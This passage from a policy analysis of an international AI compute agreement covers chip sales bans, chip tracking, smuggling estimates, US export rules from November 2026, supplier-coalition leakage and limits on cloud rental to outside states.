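The chips that an outside state owns before a sales ban stay useful well after newer generations launch. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, found that in December 2025, 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented clusters still relied mainly on Nvidia's Hopper chips, the generation that began with the H100 in 2022.

The faster others buy chips, the further the state falls behind. Epoch AI, a research group that measures trends in AI, estimates that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Suppose an outside state has 100,000 H100-equivalents when the ban begins, its purchases had been growing 2.5-fold a year, and each chip works for five years. About 61,000 of those H100-equivalents would be less than a year old. Suppose also that a member state starts with the same fleet and keeps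 increasing its purchases 2.5-fold a year.

| Years after the ban | Outside state's working chips | Member's chips, in H100-equivalents | Outside state's fleet as a share of the member's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | 100,000 | 100% |
| 1 | 98,400 | 250,000 | 39% |
| 2 | 94,600 | 625,000 | 15% |
| 3 | 84,900 | 1,560,000 | 5% |
| 4 | 60,600 | 3,910,000 | 2% |
| 5 | 0 | 9,770,000 | 0% |

The outside state's fleet hardly shrinks for three years, but its position relative to the member worsens almost immediately. Suppose the largest training projects need 50,000 chips on the day of the ban. If these projects grow 2.5-fold a year, as the state's purchases did before the ban, they will need more chips than the state's whole fleet after about nine months. If both growth rates are 40 percent a year instead, this will happen during the second year.

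If the state stockpiles by doubling its chip purchases in the year before the ban, it starts with about 161,000 chips. The largest projects outgrow that supply after 15 months, only six months later than they would without the stockpiling.

The result is much worse for containment. At 40 percent of peak speed, 100,000 H100s reach MIRI's limit of 10^24 operations in about seven hours. Four years into the ban, the remaining 60,600 could still reach it in less than 12 hours. The original fleet would take about nine and a half months to reach Aguirre's limit of 10^27 operations, so a ban on growth does constrain the state under that limit. An agreement with a low limit therefore cannot rely on a sales ban alone against a state that already has a large fleet. It also needs some arrangement for the existing chips, and members first have to know where those chips are.

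### Tracking chips after the sale

A chip registry like the one Belfield proposes works best if it records chips at the factory, since few factories make them. Chips made before the registry begins need to be counted separately.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend tracking chips rather than searching for secret data centres. Developers can increasingly spread one training run across many sites, and a hidden site may be hard to find, but the supply chain for chips is narrow enough to watch. Governments would first locate the chips, through declarations and inspections or by monitoring factories, and then keep monitoring them.

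The simpler of two proposed ways to check that chips stay in a data centre is to send inspectors to count them and install cameras, so that nobody can remove them unnoticed. This needs no new technology, but the host state has to let the inspectors in. A visit without cameras, which is what export officials usually mean by an end-use check, shows only that the chips were there on that day.

The other way is to have the chip prove roughly where it is. A server at a known place sends it a message, and the chip returns a signed reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds of the message being sent, the chip must be less than 1,000 kilometres away. A prompt reply to a server in Singapore would rule out China, which is about 2,000 kilometres away at its nearest point. A slow reply proves little, because network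 delays can also cause it.

The check depends on a secret key, stored in the chip, that signs the reply. Scher and Thiergart warn that anyone who extracted the key could fake the chip's location, so the hardware would need better protection against tampering. They expect the method to need new chips, or a second processor beside each existing one. It would therefore cover few of the chips an outside state already has.

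The main US proposal to make location checks compulsory has been the Chip Security Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in Congress in May 2025. As introduced, it would have given the Commerce Department 180 days after enactment to require location verification on controlled chips before export. It would also have made exporters tell BIS if they learned that a chip had gone somewhere it should not. BIS took a different approach in a new rule in November 2026. None of the duties listed in National Law Review's account of the rule requires a chip to report its location.

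### How many chips have gone astray

The best estimate of chip diversion to China, from Epoch AI, is a median of 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with 90 percent confidence that the total is between 290,000 and 1.6 million. The lower end rests on indictments and investigative reporting, which point to nearly 300,000 diverted or missing H100-equivalents, though some of these cases are still allegations. The upper end depends on how much smuggling goes undetected.

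An earlier study by the Center for a New American Security, CNAS (2025), found 132 listings for controlled chips in a search of three Chinese online marketplaces. Sellers' claimed stock implied about 100,000 H100s as of December 2024, though CNAS considered these data patchy and probably unreliable. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers* gives a figure of 1.5 million smuggled Nvidia chips, citing only unnamed sources.

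Customs records provide a separate check for smuggling. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China reported $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia reported only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The gap is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips, but it does not prove smuggling, since countries often record the same trade differently.

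Epoch AI's median estimate of diverted chips is only about 3 percent of the world's stock of AI computing power, but roughly a third of China's. A tracking system can therefore account for 97 percent of all chips and still leave one country with a large illegal supply. Epoch AI's figures imply a world total of about 22 million H100-equivalents. If China would have held a fifth of that without sales restrictions, or 4.4 million, then diverted chips would have met 15 percent of its demand, before counting legal purchases or Chinese chips. For a state deciding whether to join an agreement, diverted chips add to the computing power it can get while staying outside.

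Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out computing power, is at the centre of the largest case under investigation. The Department of Justice (2026) published an official timeline with the Commerce Department in November:

- In 2024 Commerce began investigating Megaspeed for possible export violations.
- In May 2025 its investigators asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to the company.
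- In June 2025 Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. BIS agents and Singaporean officials inspected the company in person and interviewed its chief executive.
- The Department of Justice then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026) points out that the statement announces no charges against Megaspeed. The 17 defendants mentioned in the statement face charges in six semiconductor-smuggling investigations.

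Press accounts suggest that large deliveries continued after the inspection. Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company* cites a New York Times report that a Malaysian subsidiary received Nvidia chips for another eight months. NDTV's *Alice Huang's Ties With Gaming Tycoons And Crime Syndicates* summarizes a Financial Times investigation, in which trade data show the subsidiary importing $4.6 billion of hardware into Malaysia between December 2024 and December 2025. It may be that only some of this hardware went on to China. One of the two Tom's Hardware articles values the chips that Megaspeed allegedly helped divert at about $2 billion, and the other at $7.5 billion.

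Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Nvidia said in December 2025 that its own review had found no evidence of diversion, according to UA.News' *US investigates Megaspeed over suspected Nvidia chip smuggling to China*. Nvidia has since told the Financial Times that it put Megaspeed and a subsidiary on its block list in 2025, and that it refuses a sale when a server maker names Megaspeed as the buyer. Nvidia has also argued that the Commerce Department allowed it to ship to Megaspeed, Tom's Hardware reports. In a letter quoted in MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*, Senator Maria Cantwell blames the department, saying it delayed restrictions despite repeated warnings.

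Whatever the investigation finds, the case shows why one inspection and a supplier's block list are not enough. Nvidia's rule works only if the server maker names the final customer. Under a treaty registry, the server maker would have to record that customer and its parent company before shipping, and inspectors would later recount the chips.

### The November 2026 rule for five countries and for chip factories

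In response to diversion through third countries, the Bureau of Industry and Security has required exporters since 19 November 2026 to get a licence before sending advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. The Bureau describes the risk of diversion in these countries as higher than normal. The Commerce Secretary can add other countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. According to Holland & Knight, shipments to the United Arab Emirates now also need a licence, unless they involve only preapproved companies.

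Officials decide each application individually. According to National Law Review, they consider US security, how well the country enforces its own export controls, and how closely it works with BIS. These criteria are reasonable for a treaty because a government can improve its enforcement and cooperation. A treaty should also state what level of enforcement would end the licence requirement.

Buyers with headquarters or a parent company in the United States are exempt from the five-country requirement if the exporter files monthly reports. The reports list the parties, their parent companies and the final destination, along with the model, TPP, quantity and date of each transaction. They could be the start of a chip registry, though only for exempt sales. Other countries would have good reason to object to the exemption, because it lets an American cloud company in Malaysia receive chips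 more easily than a Malaysian one. A treaty could base the exemption on inspections of the data centre rather than the owner's nationality.

Under the rule, countries that tolerate evasion could also face import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status in the US control system. Malaysia had already begun to respond to concern about diversion. Shortly before the rule appeared, The Vanguard USA reported that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and electricity use, according to the country's trade minister.

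New duties for foundries and packaging companies stop outside companies from having their own AI chips made. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) had already tightened the checks on such orders. It requires factories to presume that certain advanced logic chips are controlled data-centre chips unless they can show otherwise.

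The November rule removes two ways of overcoming that presumption when the designer or its parent company is in China, another country on US control lists, or one of the five newly restricted countries. The designer now generally needs approved or authorized status. Factories also need a licence to ship data-centre chips to any destination if the designer has neither status. Holland & Knight notes that Israeli companies cannot qualify as authorized, so they face immediate disruption unless BIS has already approved them.

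These duties reach well beyond AI. *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers* cites a Nikkei Asia report that TSMC put some orders from Chinese and other designers on hold while it checked whether they complied. One of Nikkei's sources said the rule affected processors for phones and self-driving cars, as well as other consumer chips. The 16- and 14-nanometre production processes concerned are about ten years old.

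The same article reports that having fewer than 30 billion transistors and no HBM is no longer enough to clear a chip. BIS might distrust that cutoff because a chip just under it could still exceed the TPP threshold of 4,800. An H100 has 80 billion transistors and a TPP of 15,800, or about 200 per billion transistors. At the same ratio, a chip with 30 billion transistors would have a TPP of about 5,900.

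A treaty could spare more ordinary trade by setting a lower cutoff. At the H100's efficiency, a chip with fewer than 8 billion transistors would score below 1,600 and fall outside both US tiers. Automatically exempting chips below that size, or a somewhat smaller size to leave a margin for more efficient designs, would clear many simpler chips for cars and household goods. The packaging company would have to add up the transistors on all the dies in each package, since several small dies can work as a single large chip. Leading phone processors have around 20 billion transistors and would still need a test certificate, but one certificate could cover every copy of the same design.

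## Working out which states must take part

A ban on chip sales does little if the states outside it can supply each other. Before it takes effect, the members must include enough of the states that make AI chips and their parts. How many are enough depends on two quantities. Let q be the share of world output that suppliers outside the agreement control, and d the share of world demand that comes from buyers outside it. Leaving smuggling aside, the most that outside buyers can obtain, as a share of what they want, is:

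leakage = q ÷ d, up to a maximum of 100 percent

If suppliers outside the agreement make 5 percent of the world's AI chips and buyers outside it want 20 percent, those buyers can get a quarter of what they want, so leakage is 25 percent. If they want only 5 percent, they can get all of it. A coalition that controls 95 percent of supply can therefore fail completely to restrict a small group of outside buyers.

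### Who supplies each stage

Few companies make the parts of an AI chip. Belfield counts 6 to 59 manufacturers for each item on the nuclear suppliers' control list, but only one to three at many steps of the AI supply chain. According to the notes to MIRI's draft treaty, on the website If Anyone Builds It, probably only two or three plants run the five-nanometre process used to make most AI chips. The shares for TSMC and ASML below come from those notes, and the figures for 2026 are based on estimates by Epoch AI.

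| Stage | Main companies | States | Share of world supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia, Google, AMD, Amazon | United States | Nvidia alone uses about 52% of the world's HBM in 2026 |
| High-bandwidth memory (HBM) | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, United States | About 99% in 2026 |
| Advanced logic chips | TSMC | Taiwan | About 90% |
| Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest circuits | ASML | Netherlands | 100% |
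| Machines for etching, coating and inspection | Applied Materials, Lam Research, KLA, Tokyo Electron | United States, Japan | Divided between the two |
| Machines for bonding chips in stacks | EV Group, Besi, Applied Materials | Austria, Netherlands, United States | EV Group is the only maker Epoch AI lists for bonding whole wafers |

The HBM figure follows from China's small output. Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 Nvidia could have 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, can get from Chinese factories. If Nvidia uses 52 percent of the world's supply, Huawei gets about 0.7 percent. Adding other Chinese designers' HBM brings China's share to about 1 percent. The same calculation gives about 6 percent for 2028.

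China's memory makers need better manufacturing as well as more factories. CXMT, the largest, has started making the generation of HBM that South Korean companies first shipped in 2022, but only a fifth of its output is usable, according to Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*.

Controls on the other machines have gaps. US rules cover Lam Research's machines for etching vertical connections through silicon, but Epoch AI lists Tokyo Electron's competing machines as uncontrolled. Export controls also leave out most machines that bond one chip on top of another. Huawei needs these machines for its plan to stack processors in AI chips from 2030. Besi, a Dutch maker of these machines, earned 45 percent of its revenue in China in the last quarter of 2025, up from about 27 percent in the first half of that year.

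### The smallest coalition that could work

A chipmaker needs all of these inputs at once, so the scarcest one limits its output:

chips outsiders can make = the smallest of (chips they have processors for, chips they have memory for, chips they can package)

In principle, members therefore need to control only one stage. South Korea and the United States could together control HBM, and the Netherlands could control EUV machines alone. But withholding lithography machines takes years to have an effect, and chipmakers can partly do without HBM. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, half of which use a slower kind of memory. These chips are suited to processing a user's question but slow at generating the answer.

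A dependable coalition would start with the United States, Taiwan and South Korea, which together design and make nearly all advanced AI chips and their memory. The Netherlands and Japan would have to join before outsiders could equip new factories, and Austria would have to join before stacked processors became common. The MATCH Act, a bill in the US Congress, would press the Dutch and Japanese governments to tighten their controls on chipmaking equipment, according to The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang is back*. This suggests that the United States cannot cut off the supply of that equipment on its own.

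The US government can already stop many foreign companies from selling to a particular buyer, because its foreign direct product rule extends US export controls to goods made abroad with US technology. It could use this power before the other supplier states joined, but the restriction would then last only as long as the US government chose to keep it.

### Why the ozone threshold would not work for AI

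The Montreal Protocol's entry into force depended partly on its members' share of world demand. Under UNEP's *Article 16*, the treaty needed at least 11 ratifications, from states or regional organizations that together accounted for two thirds of estimated world consumption of the controlled chemicals in 1986. It would take effect on 1 January 1989, or 90 days after meeting these conditions if that came later. A note in the treaty text published by Qanoon, an Omani legal database, confirms that the treaty met them in time for the January date.

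Counting consumption made sense because the treaty mainly required states to reduce it. Each government knew that most other large users would make the same cuts. The threshold also meant that the import ban would close most of the world market to producers outside the treaty.

An AI agreement could determine which states must take part by their installed computing power, chip output or number of frontier developers (companies that train the most advanced models). Each measure would bring in a different set of states.

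**Installed computing power.** Epoch AI estimates from customs records that 72 percent of the AI computing power added since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China. If the agreement required members to hold two-thirds of this computing power before it started, the United States and any ten small states could start it without Taiwan, South Korea or the Netherlands. No group could start it without the United States, because all other countries together hold 28 percent.

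The drafters would also have to choose whether to count chips by location or by owner. Five US companies owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, including chips in their data centres abroad. Epoch AI's estimates of Chinese ownership leave out smuggled chips. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that Washington needs a customer-identification scheme to find out how China is using computing power.

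A fixed base year like 1986 would go out of date quickly. If the stock of computing power grows 2.5-fold a year, a two-year-old base covers only 16 percent of the current stock.

Counting chip output by the designer's headquarters would credit most of it to the United States, while counting it by factory location would credit most of it to Taiwan, which probably could not ratify the agreement. A threshold based on factory location might therefore never be met unless the agreement also counted a declaration by Taiwan that it accepts the same duties.

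**Frontier developers.** Nearly all frontier developers are American or Chinese, so choosing states by where these companies are based would require both governments to join. This measure suits an agreement to limit training, but it ignores the states that supply the chips. It also ignores countries that have large data centres but no frontier developer, although the owners could switch those data centres to training. This could be a large omission, because most AI computing power is probably used outside the frontier companies.

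The agreement could set separate thresholds for when its limits on AI and its trade restriction take effect. The limits could begin once the main developers' home states had joined. The trade restriction could begin once members controlled enough of the supply of advanced logic chips, high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and lithography machines to keep leakage below a chosen level. If outsiders account for 10 percent of chip demand and members will tolerate leakage equal to 25 percent of that demand, outside suppliers can make at most 2.5 percent of all chips.

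### Leakage with China inside and outside

China has by far the largest AI chip industry outside the likely supplier coalition. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce 880,000 H100-equivalents in 2026, against 23 million for Nvidia. The calculation below uses these figures and makes five assumptions:

- Without a ban, China would buy the equivalent of a fifth of Nvidia's output. This leaves out chips from Google, Amazon and AMD, so it probably understates Chinese demand and overstates leakage.
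- Huawei makes 80 percent of China's AI computing power in 2026, as Epoch AI assumes. Total Chinese output is then 1.1 million H100-equivalents.
- In 2028, Nvidia produces 100 million H100-equivalents and Huawei 1 million, using only Chinese-made HBM. Huawei's expected share of that memory implies about 1.5 million for all Chinese companies.
- Smugglers divert 3 percent of Nvidia's output to China, the same proportion as in Epoch AI's estimate for the world's existing stock.
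- Nobody outside the agreement can rent chips in member states.

The table also includes a smaller outside state that wants 50,000 H100-equivalents a year. It assumes that smuggling can meet 15 percent of that state's demand, as it does for China.

| Case | Yearly demand | Chips from outside suppliers | Diverted chips | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China outside, 2026 | 4.6 million | 1.1 million | 0.7 million | 39% |
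| China outside, 2028 | 20 million | 1.5 million | 3 million | 23% |
| China and South Korea outside, 2028 | 20 million | 11.5 million | 3 million | 73% |
| Smaller state outside, China also outside and willing to supply it | 50,000 | 50,000 | None needed | 100% |
| Smaller state outside, China inside | 50,000 | None | 7,500 | 15% |

Leakage to China falls between 2026 and 2028 because Nvidia's output grows quickly while China runs out of foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million stacks of HBM before US controls on it took effect. About a third of Huawei's 2026 chips depend on that stockpile or on smuggled HBM, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out this year.

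The third row shows the possible effect of South Korea's absence. It is based on an existing scenario in which Huawei obtains ten times as much foreign HBM as it gets from Chinese factories. Epoch AI considers this implausible for smugglers, since the memory would cost over $40 billion, but South Korean companies could sell it openly if their government stayed outside the agreement. The result is an upper limit, because Huawei would also need enough processors, and SMIC, the Chinese foundry that makes them, is already running at 98 percent of capacity. Turning a wafer into a finished Huawei chip takes about eight months, compared with about three months at TSMC, according to JP Morgan estimates cited by Tom's Hardware.

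Whether China joins matters much more for smaller states. Supplying one state with 50,000 H100-equivalents would take less than 5 percent of China's 2026 output. China is short of chips itself, so it would probably supply only a few close partners, but the members could not count on their ban to persuade those partners to join.

Other estimates of Huawei's output are similar or lower. The Council on Foreign Relations put it at 4 percent of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027, even assuming that Huawei makes four million chips in 2027. The Hudson Institute cites an Institute for Progress estimate of 1 to 2 percent of US output in 2026. On that estimate, if China wanted an amount equal to a fifth of US output, Huawei would meet roughly 5 to 12 percent of the demand.

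Chinese companies could supply most of China's AI processors and still leave it with far fewer than it wants. The bank UBS expects their share to reach nearly 90 percent in 2028, up from 40 percent last year, Hindustan Times reports, but this is a share of the chips China obtains. With 1.5 million H100-equivalents from Chinese companies and 170,000 from abroad, the domestic share would be 90 percent, yet China would have less than a tenth of the 20 million assumed in the table.

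The position could change by 2030. Epoch AI calculates that Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents that year in an optimistic scenario for Chinese memory production. This would cover 60 to 90 percent of the 2028 demand in the table, though China's demand would probably have grown by 2030. A coalition of suppliers that excludes China should plan for its control over supply to weaken.

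Even at 39 percent leakage, China would gain a great deal of computing power by joining. Its government may value this less than its companies do, since it has withheld approval for about 600,000 H200s to enter from Hong Kong. The same leakage is far too high for containment, because the chips China makes in one year, running together at 40 percent of peak speed, would reach Aguirre's limit of 10^27 operations in about 26 days. An agreement meant to stop dangerous training everywhere therefore needs China as a member. One meant mainly to attract smaller states could begin without China if China did not supply them.

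### A coalition without the United States

In theory, a coalition of middle powers led by Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands would have great leverage over the United States, which holds 72 percent of the AI computing power added since 2022. Even if US factories made all the advanced logic chips that TSMC does not, they would meet only about 14 percent of US demand, assuming AI chips kept their present share of production. The United States could raise that figure by switching some production from phone and computer chips to AI chips.

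But the coalition would give up its main customers. Countries other than the United States and China together hold only about 18 percent of AI computing power. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* assumes that by 2031 Europe will have around 5 percent and all other countries except the United States and China around 11 percent. TSMC and the South Korean memory makers could not replace their American buyers with customers inside the coalition.

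Washington could also retaliate quickly. Factories in Taiwan and South Korea use machines from the US companies Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, and ASML makes its EUV machines' light sources in San Diego. Nvidia could withhold its chip designs, which would leave TSMC with idle production lines while it waited for other designs.

Both sides would suffer, and the coalition's members would take losses immediately. A narrower threat, such as delaying new lithography machines until Washington accepts inspections, would harm them less and be easier to sustain. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) recommends a slower approach, in which middle powers diversify their digital infrastructure to depend less on US and Chinese companies.

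### When new members make staying out more costly

Supporters of trade restrictions hope for a tipping effect, in which each new member makes staying outside the agreement harder for the rest. This works when the new member is a supplier, but a member that is only a buyer can have the opposite effect.

Suppose ten outside states each want 100,000 AI chips a year, and an outside supplier can sell them 300,000 in total, which meets 30 percent of their demand. If five of them join the agreement, the other five share the same 300,000 chips and can meet 60 percent of their demand. Once seven have joined, the last three can buy all the chips they want. If the supplier joins instead, all ten lose their source.

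The tipping argument therefore holds only if no supplier outside the agreement can replace members' exports to the states that have not joined. At present this is true for large buyers, because China cannot meet its own needs, but not for a few small states that China wants to supply. Members should so recruit the remaining suppliers before they recruit more buyers.

If members banned imports of AI services from outside states, it would matter more whether the states that buy those services joined, because each new member would close another market to outside AI companies. The ban would put pressure on states that want to export AI services, but not on those that only want chips for their own use.

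### Whether chips still limit AI development

All of this assumes that states need large numbers of advanced chips to develop powerful AI. Chatham House argues that the idea of chips as a permanent chokepoint is outdated, for three reasons. Smuggling makes the controls hard to enforce. Developers can improve models through better algorithms and more efficient use of hardware. And countries increasingly benefit from using AI across the economy, which often requires only small models.

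Chinese companies provide some support for this view. Their best models have recently been only about six months behind American ones, according to Hindustan Times. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* reports a claim by Z.ai, a Beijing developer, that its GLM-5.4, with 750 billion weights, matches models three to four times its size. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines the delivery company Meituan's claim to have trained a model with one trillion weights on 50,000 Chinese-made chips. In The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs*, an education company's founder says the latest US rules have barely affected businesses that build applications, since few of them train their own models.

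The developers of China's largest models describe a tighter limit. In January 2026 Justin Lin, who led work on Alibaba's Qwen models, put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the leading US developers within three to five years at 20 percent or less. He said that serving customers used most of Alibaba's computing power and left little for research. At the same conference Tang Jie, Z.ai's founder, said the gap with the United States might be widening (Mint's *Chinese AI developers say they can’t beat America without better chips* quotes both). But by June Tang was predicting that a Chinese company would match Anthropic's Fable model before early 2027.

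Since November, when Washington restricted Chinese companies' use of data centres abroad, several have warned of delays. CNA's *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* reports that Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the new rule "sets everyone back in China". Moonshot AI, which trains its models largely on rented chips abroad, expects the time between major releases to grow from six months to at least a year if it loses that access entirely, according to a source cited by The Business Times. Z.ai is also behind schedule, but partly because US companies have made it harder to train on their models' answers. These forecasts came within weeks of the rule, and companies may find other suppliers.

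China's success in AI so far is weaker evidence against chip restrictions than it seems. According to an Institute for Progress estimate cited by Hindustan Times, chips rented abroad supply nearly a quarter of China's AI computing power, and smuggled chips supply another fifth. Chinese developers therefore stayed close to their American rivals by using a great deal of hardware that the controls were supposed to deny them. Switching to Chinese chips has also proved difficult. Epoch AI reports that DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei chips, but went back to Nvidia after Huawei's engineers could not get a training run to finish.

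Better algorithms weaken a fixed limit on training computation, but they do less to help a state outside the agreement catch up with rivals that can use the same methods on more hardware. Chatham House recommends limits on training computation and checks on who rents cloud capacity. Both measures work only if developers still need a lot of computing power.

Moonshot's next model, K4, may provide an early test of Chatham House's argument. The company released Kimi K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026, so on the same schedule K4 would come out in January 2027. A source told The Business Times that it could slip to the middle of that year. If K4 arrives on time and matches the best US models even though Moonshot has lost its overseas chips, the argument will look much stronger.

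## Restricting cloud computing for outside states

A ban on chip sales leaves a large gap if companies in outside states can still rent the same chips. US Representative Josh Gottheimer, quoted in *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026), describes this as "simply renting what they can't buy". Suppose an outside company wants 50,000 AI chips that members refuse to sell to it. A data centre in a member state can buy that many with a presumption of approval and rent them all to the company, which can then train the same models it could if it owned the chips.

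Members could refuse to rent computing power to outsiders, require a licence for large customers, or let outsiders rent chips that inspectors monitor. The United States chose licensing in November 2026, and drafters can study the detailed wording of its rule.

### Why US export law left renting out

BIS long advised that renting out chips was not an export, because the provider ships nothing to the customer. Its October 2023 rules made this less clear by requiring a licence for advanced chips sent anywhere "for an entity" headquartered in China or another arms-embargoed state. As National Law Review points out, the wording left unclear whether a chip in Malaysia is "for" a Chinese company that only rents it. Companies that built data centres in Southeast Asia to serve Chinese customers apparently assumed that rented chips did not count as being "for" those customers.

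BIS now takes the opposite view and applies it back to 2023. According to Holland & Knight, BIS says the old rule always covered data centres where a Chinese company bought the chips or used more than half of the computing power remotely. BIS mentions no minimum size, so a data centre with 100 H100s could need a licence if a Chinese company rents 51 of them. BIS also advises companies that broke the rule under this interpretation to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past data centres "contestable". A treaty should settle the question, because members might otherwise interpret "export" differently.

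The Remote Access Security Act, a US bill, would have extended the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which gives BIS its powers, to the use of chips through cloud services. WilmerHale reports that BIS pressed Congress to pass the bill, but it had not become law by 18 November 2026.

The Remote Access Security Act looks unlikely to pass in the current Congress. *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* (Eastland) names three chip bills that congressional leaders agreed in early December to attach to the annual defence act: the AI Overwatch Act, the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act. The Remote Access Security Act is not among them. Bills that have not passed lapse when a new Congress begins in January, so supporters would have to introduce it again. Democrats will control both houses of the new Congress, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues,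 2026).

### How the November 2026 rule works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued its rule on remote access without waiting for Congress. The bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release. The law firm WilmerHale takes this as a sign that government departments disagreed about whether to issue it.

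The main provision, section 744.24 of the export regulations, attaches conditions to hardware. A supplier that wants to send listed chips, or servers containing them, to a data centre outside the United States has to take four steps:

1. Find out which of the data centre's customers have their headquarters, or an ultimate parent company with its headquarters, in Macau or an arms-embargoed country. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists 24 such countries, including China, Russia and Iran.
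2. Add up the computing power that these customers can use, or will be able to use, at the data centre and any others linked to it.
3. Obtain information about the data centre's own customer checks, including who directly or indirectly owns or controls each customer.
4. Apply for a licence if the total is more than 12 million TPP.

Data centres count as linked if a physical or digital connection lets them share work and operate as one. Suppose a cloud company in Singapore rents 300 H100s at each of three linked sites to a Chinese subsidiary. Together, the 900 H100s provide about 14.2 million TPP, so new chips for those sites need a licence. If the subsidiary rented the same 900 chips from three unconnected companies, none of them would exceed the limit.

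Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) notes that the rule does not make clear whether a data centre operator has to add together the computing power it rents to separate customers. If ten unrelated Chinese companies each rent 100 H100s from one data centre, for example, their combined access is 15.8 million TPP. A treaty meant to limit single training runs should require operators to add up only what related customers rent, while one meant to limit a whole country's computing power should require them to add up what all customers from that country rent.

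The supplier also has to consider its customers' customers. If a Japanese company rents chips to train a model for a Chinese company, the computing power it rents counts towards the limit. That computing power also counts if the Japanese company merely provides a Chinese company with a model, so the rule comes close to restricting access to the models themselves.

Suppliers need a licence only if they have "knowledge" of the restricted use, but in US export law this includes being aware that such use is highly probable. If a data centre cannot or will not provide enough information about its customers, the rule presumes that the supplier knows, and the supplier must resolve the doubt before shipping anything. This presumption is worth copying in a treaty, because without it suppliers would have an incentive not to ask about customers. But it does little about a data centre that provides false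 records, and the rule does not provide for inspections to check them.

The duty continues after delivery. A data centre might lawfully buy chips to serve local customers and then take on a large Chinese customer. BIS treats this change of use as a transfer within the country, so the operator needs a licence even though no chips have moved. The duty also applies to operators that had no part in importing the chips.

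Data centres that already served such customers above the limit have 90 days to get a licence, and applying within that time is not enough. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer calculates the deadline as 17 February 2027. Data centres that miss it "face future export restrictions", according to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) finds it unclear what happens to an operator that applies but gets no licence in time. BIS will decide applications case by case but has not said what it will consider, so operators cannot tell whether better monitoring would help their applications.

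The exemption for recommendation systems applies only if the customer uses the computing power solely to rank, filter or suggest products, services or content, and the supplier reports the arrangement to BIS. A system that generates new text or images does not qualify. Katten points out that the exemption appears to contradict the rule's introduction, which says that operators serving recommendation systems need a licence after 90 days.

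The new provision does not cover data centres inside the United States, because chips installed there have never left the country. Renting 10,000 H100s to a Chinese company would therefore require a licence under the provision if the chips were in Malaysia, but not if they were in Virginia. A treaty should apply the same limit to data centres in every member state, including the one that makes the chips.

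### Doubts about the legal authority

WilmerHale questions whether BIS has the power to impose every part of the rule. It reads the rule as regulating not only chip exports but also a service that foreign companies provide. BIS's earlier support for the Remote Access Security Act suggests the agency thought it needed a new law.

BIS calls the rule a "logical extension of existing controls". This argument is strongest when an exporter ships a chip abroad and BIS attaches conditions to its use. It is weaker when a Thai data centre that has owned its chips for a year signs a new customer, because nothing crosses a border and there may be no American company involved.

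Other governments could face the same problem, because many export laws also deal mainly with goods and technology. Signing a treaty would not necessarily give a national regulator power over computing services. Each party should therefore have to pass a law granting this power before the trade clause takes effect.

### What the 12 million TPP limit allows

By National Law Review's estimate, it takes 758 H100s to exceed the US limit. If the customer achieves 40 percent of their peak speed on 16-bit numbers, the total is:

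758 × 989.5 trillion × 0.4 = about 3 × 10^17 operations per second

At this speed a customer reaches MIRI's limit of 10^24 operations in about 39 days. A customer just below the US limit could therefore carry out a training run that MIRI's treaty would ban, without anyone needing a licence.

The 39-day figure may be too high. On the same assumptions, 16 H100s would take about five years to reach 10^24 operations, but Scher and colleagues estimate two years. The chips would match that estimate if they trained with 8-bit numbers, which doubles their peak speed, and ran at half of that peak. At that speed, the customer with 758 H100s would need 15 days.

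| Rented H100s | Time to 10^24 operations (16-bit, 40% of peak) | Time to 10^24 operations (8-bit, 50% of peak) | Time to 10^27 operations (8-bit, 50% of peak) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 years | 2 years | 2,000 years |
| 758 | 39 days | 15 days | 42 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 28 hours | 3 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 hours | 117 days |

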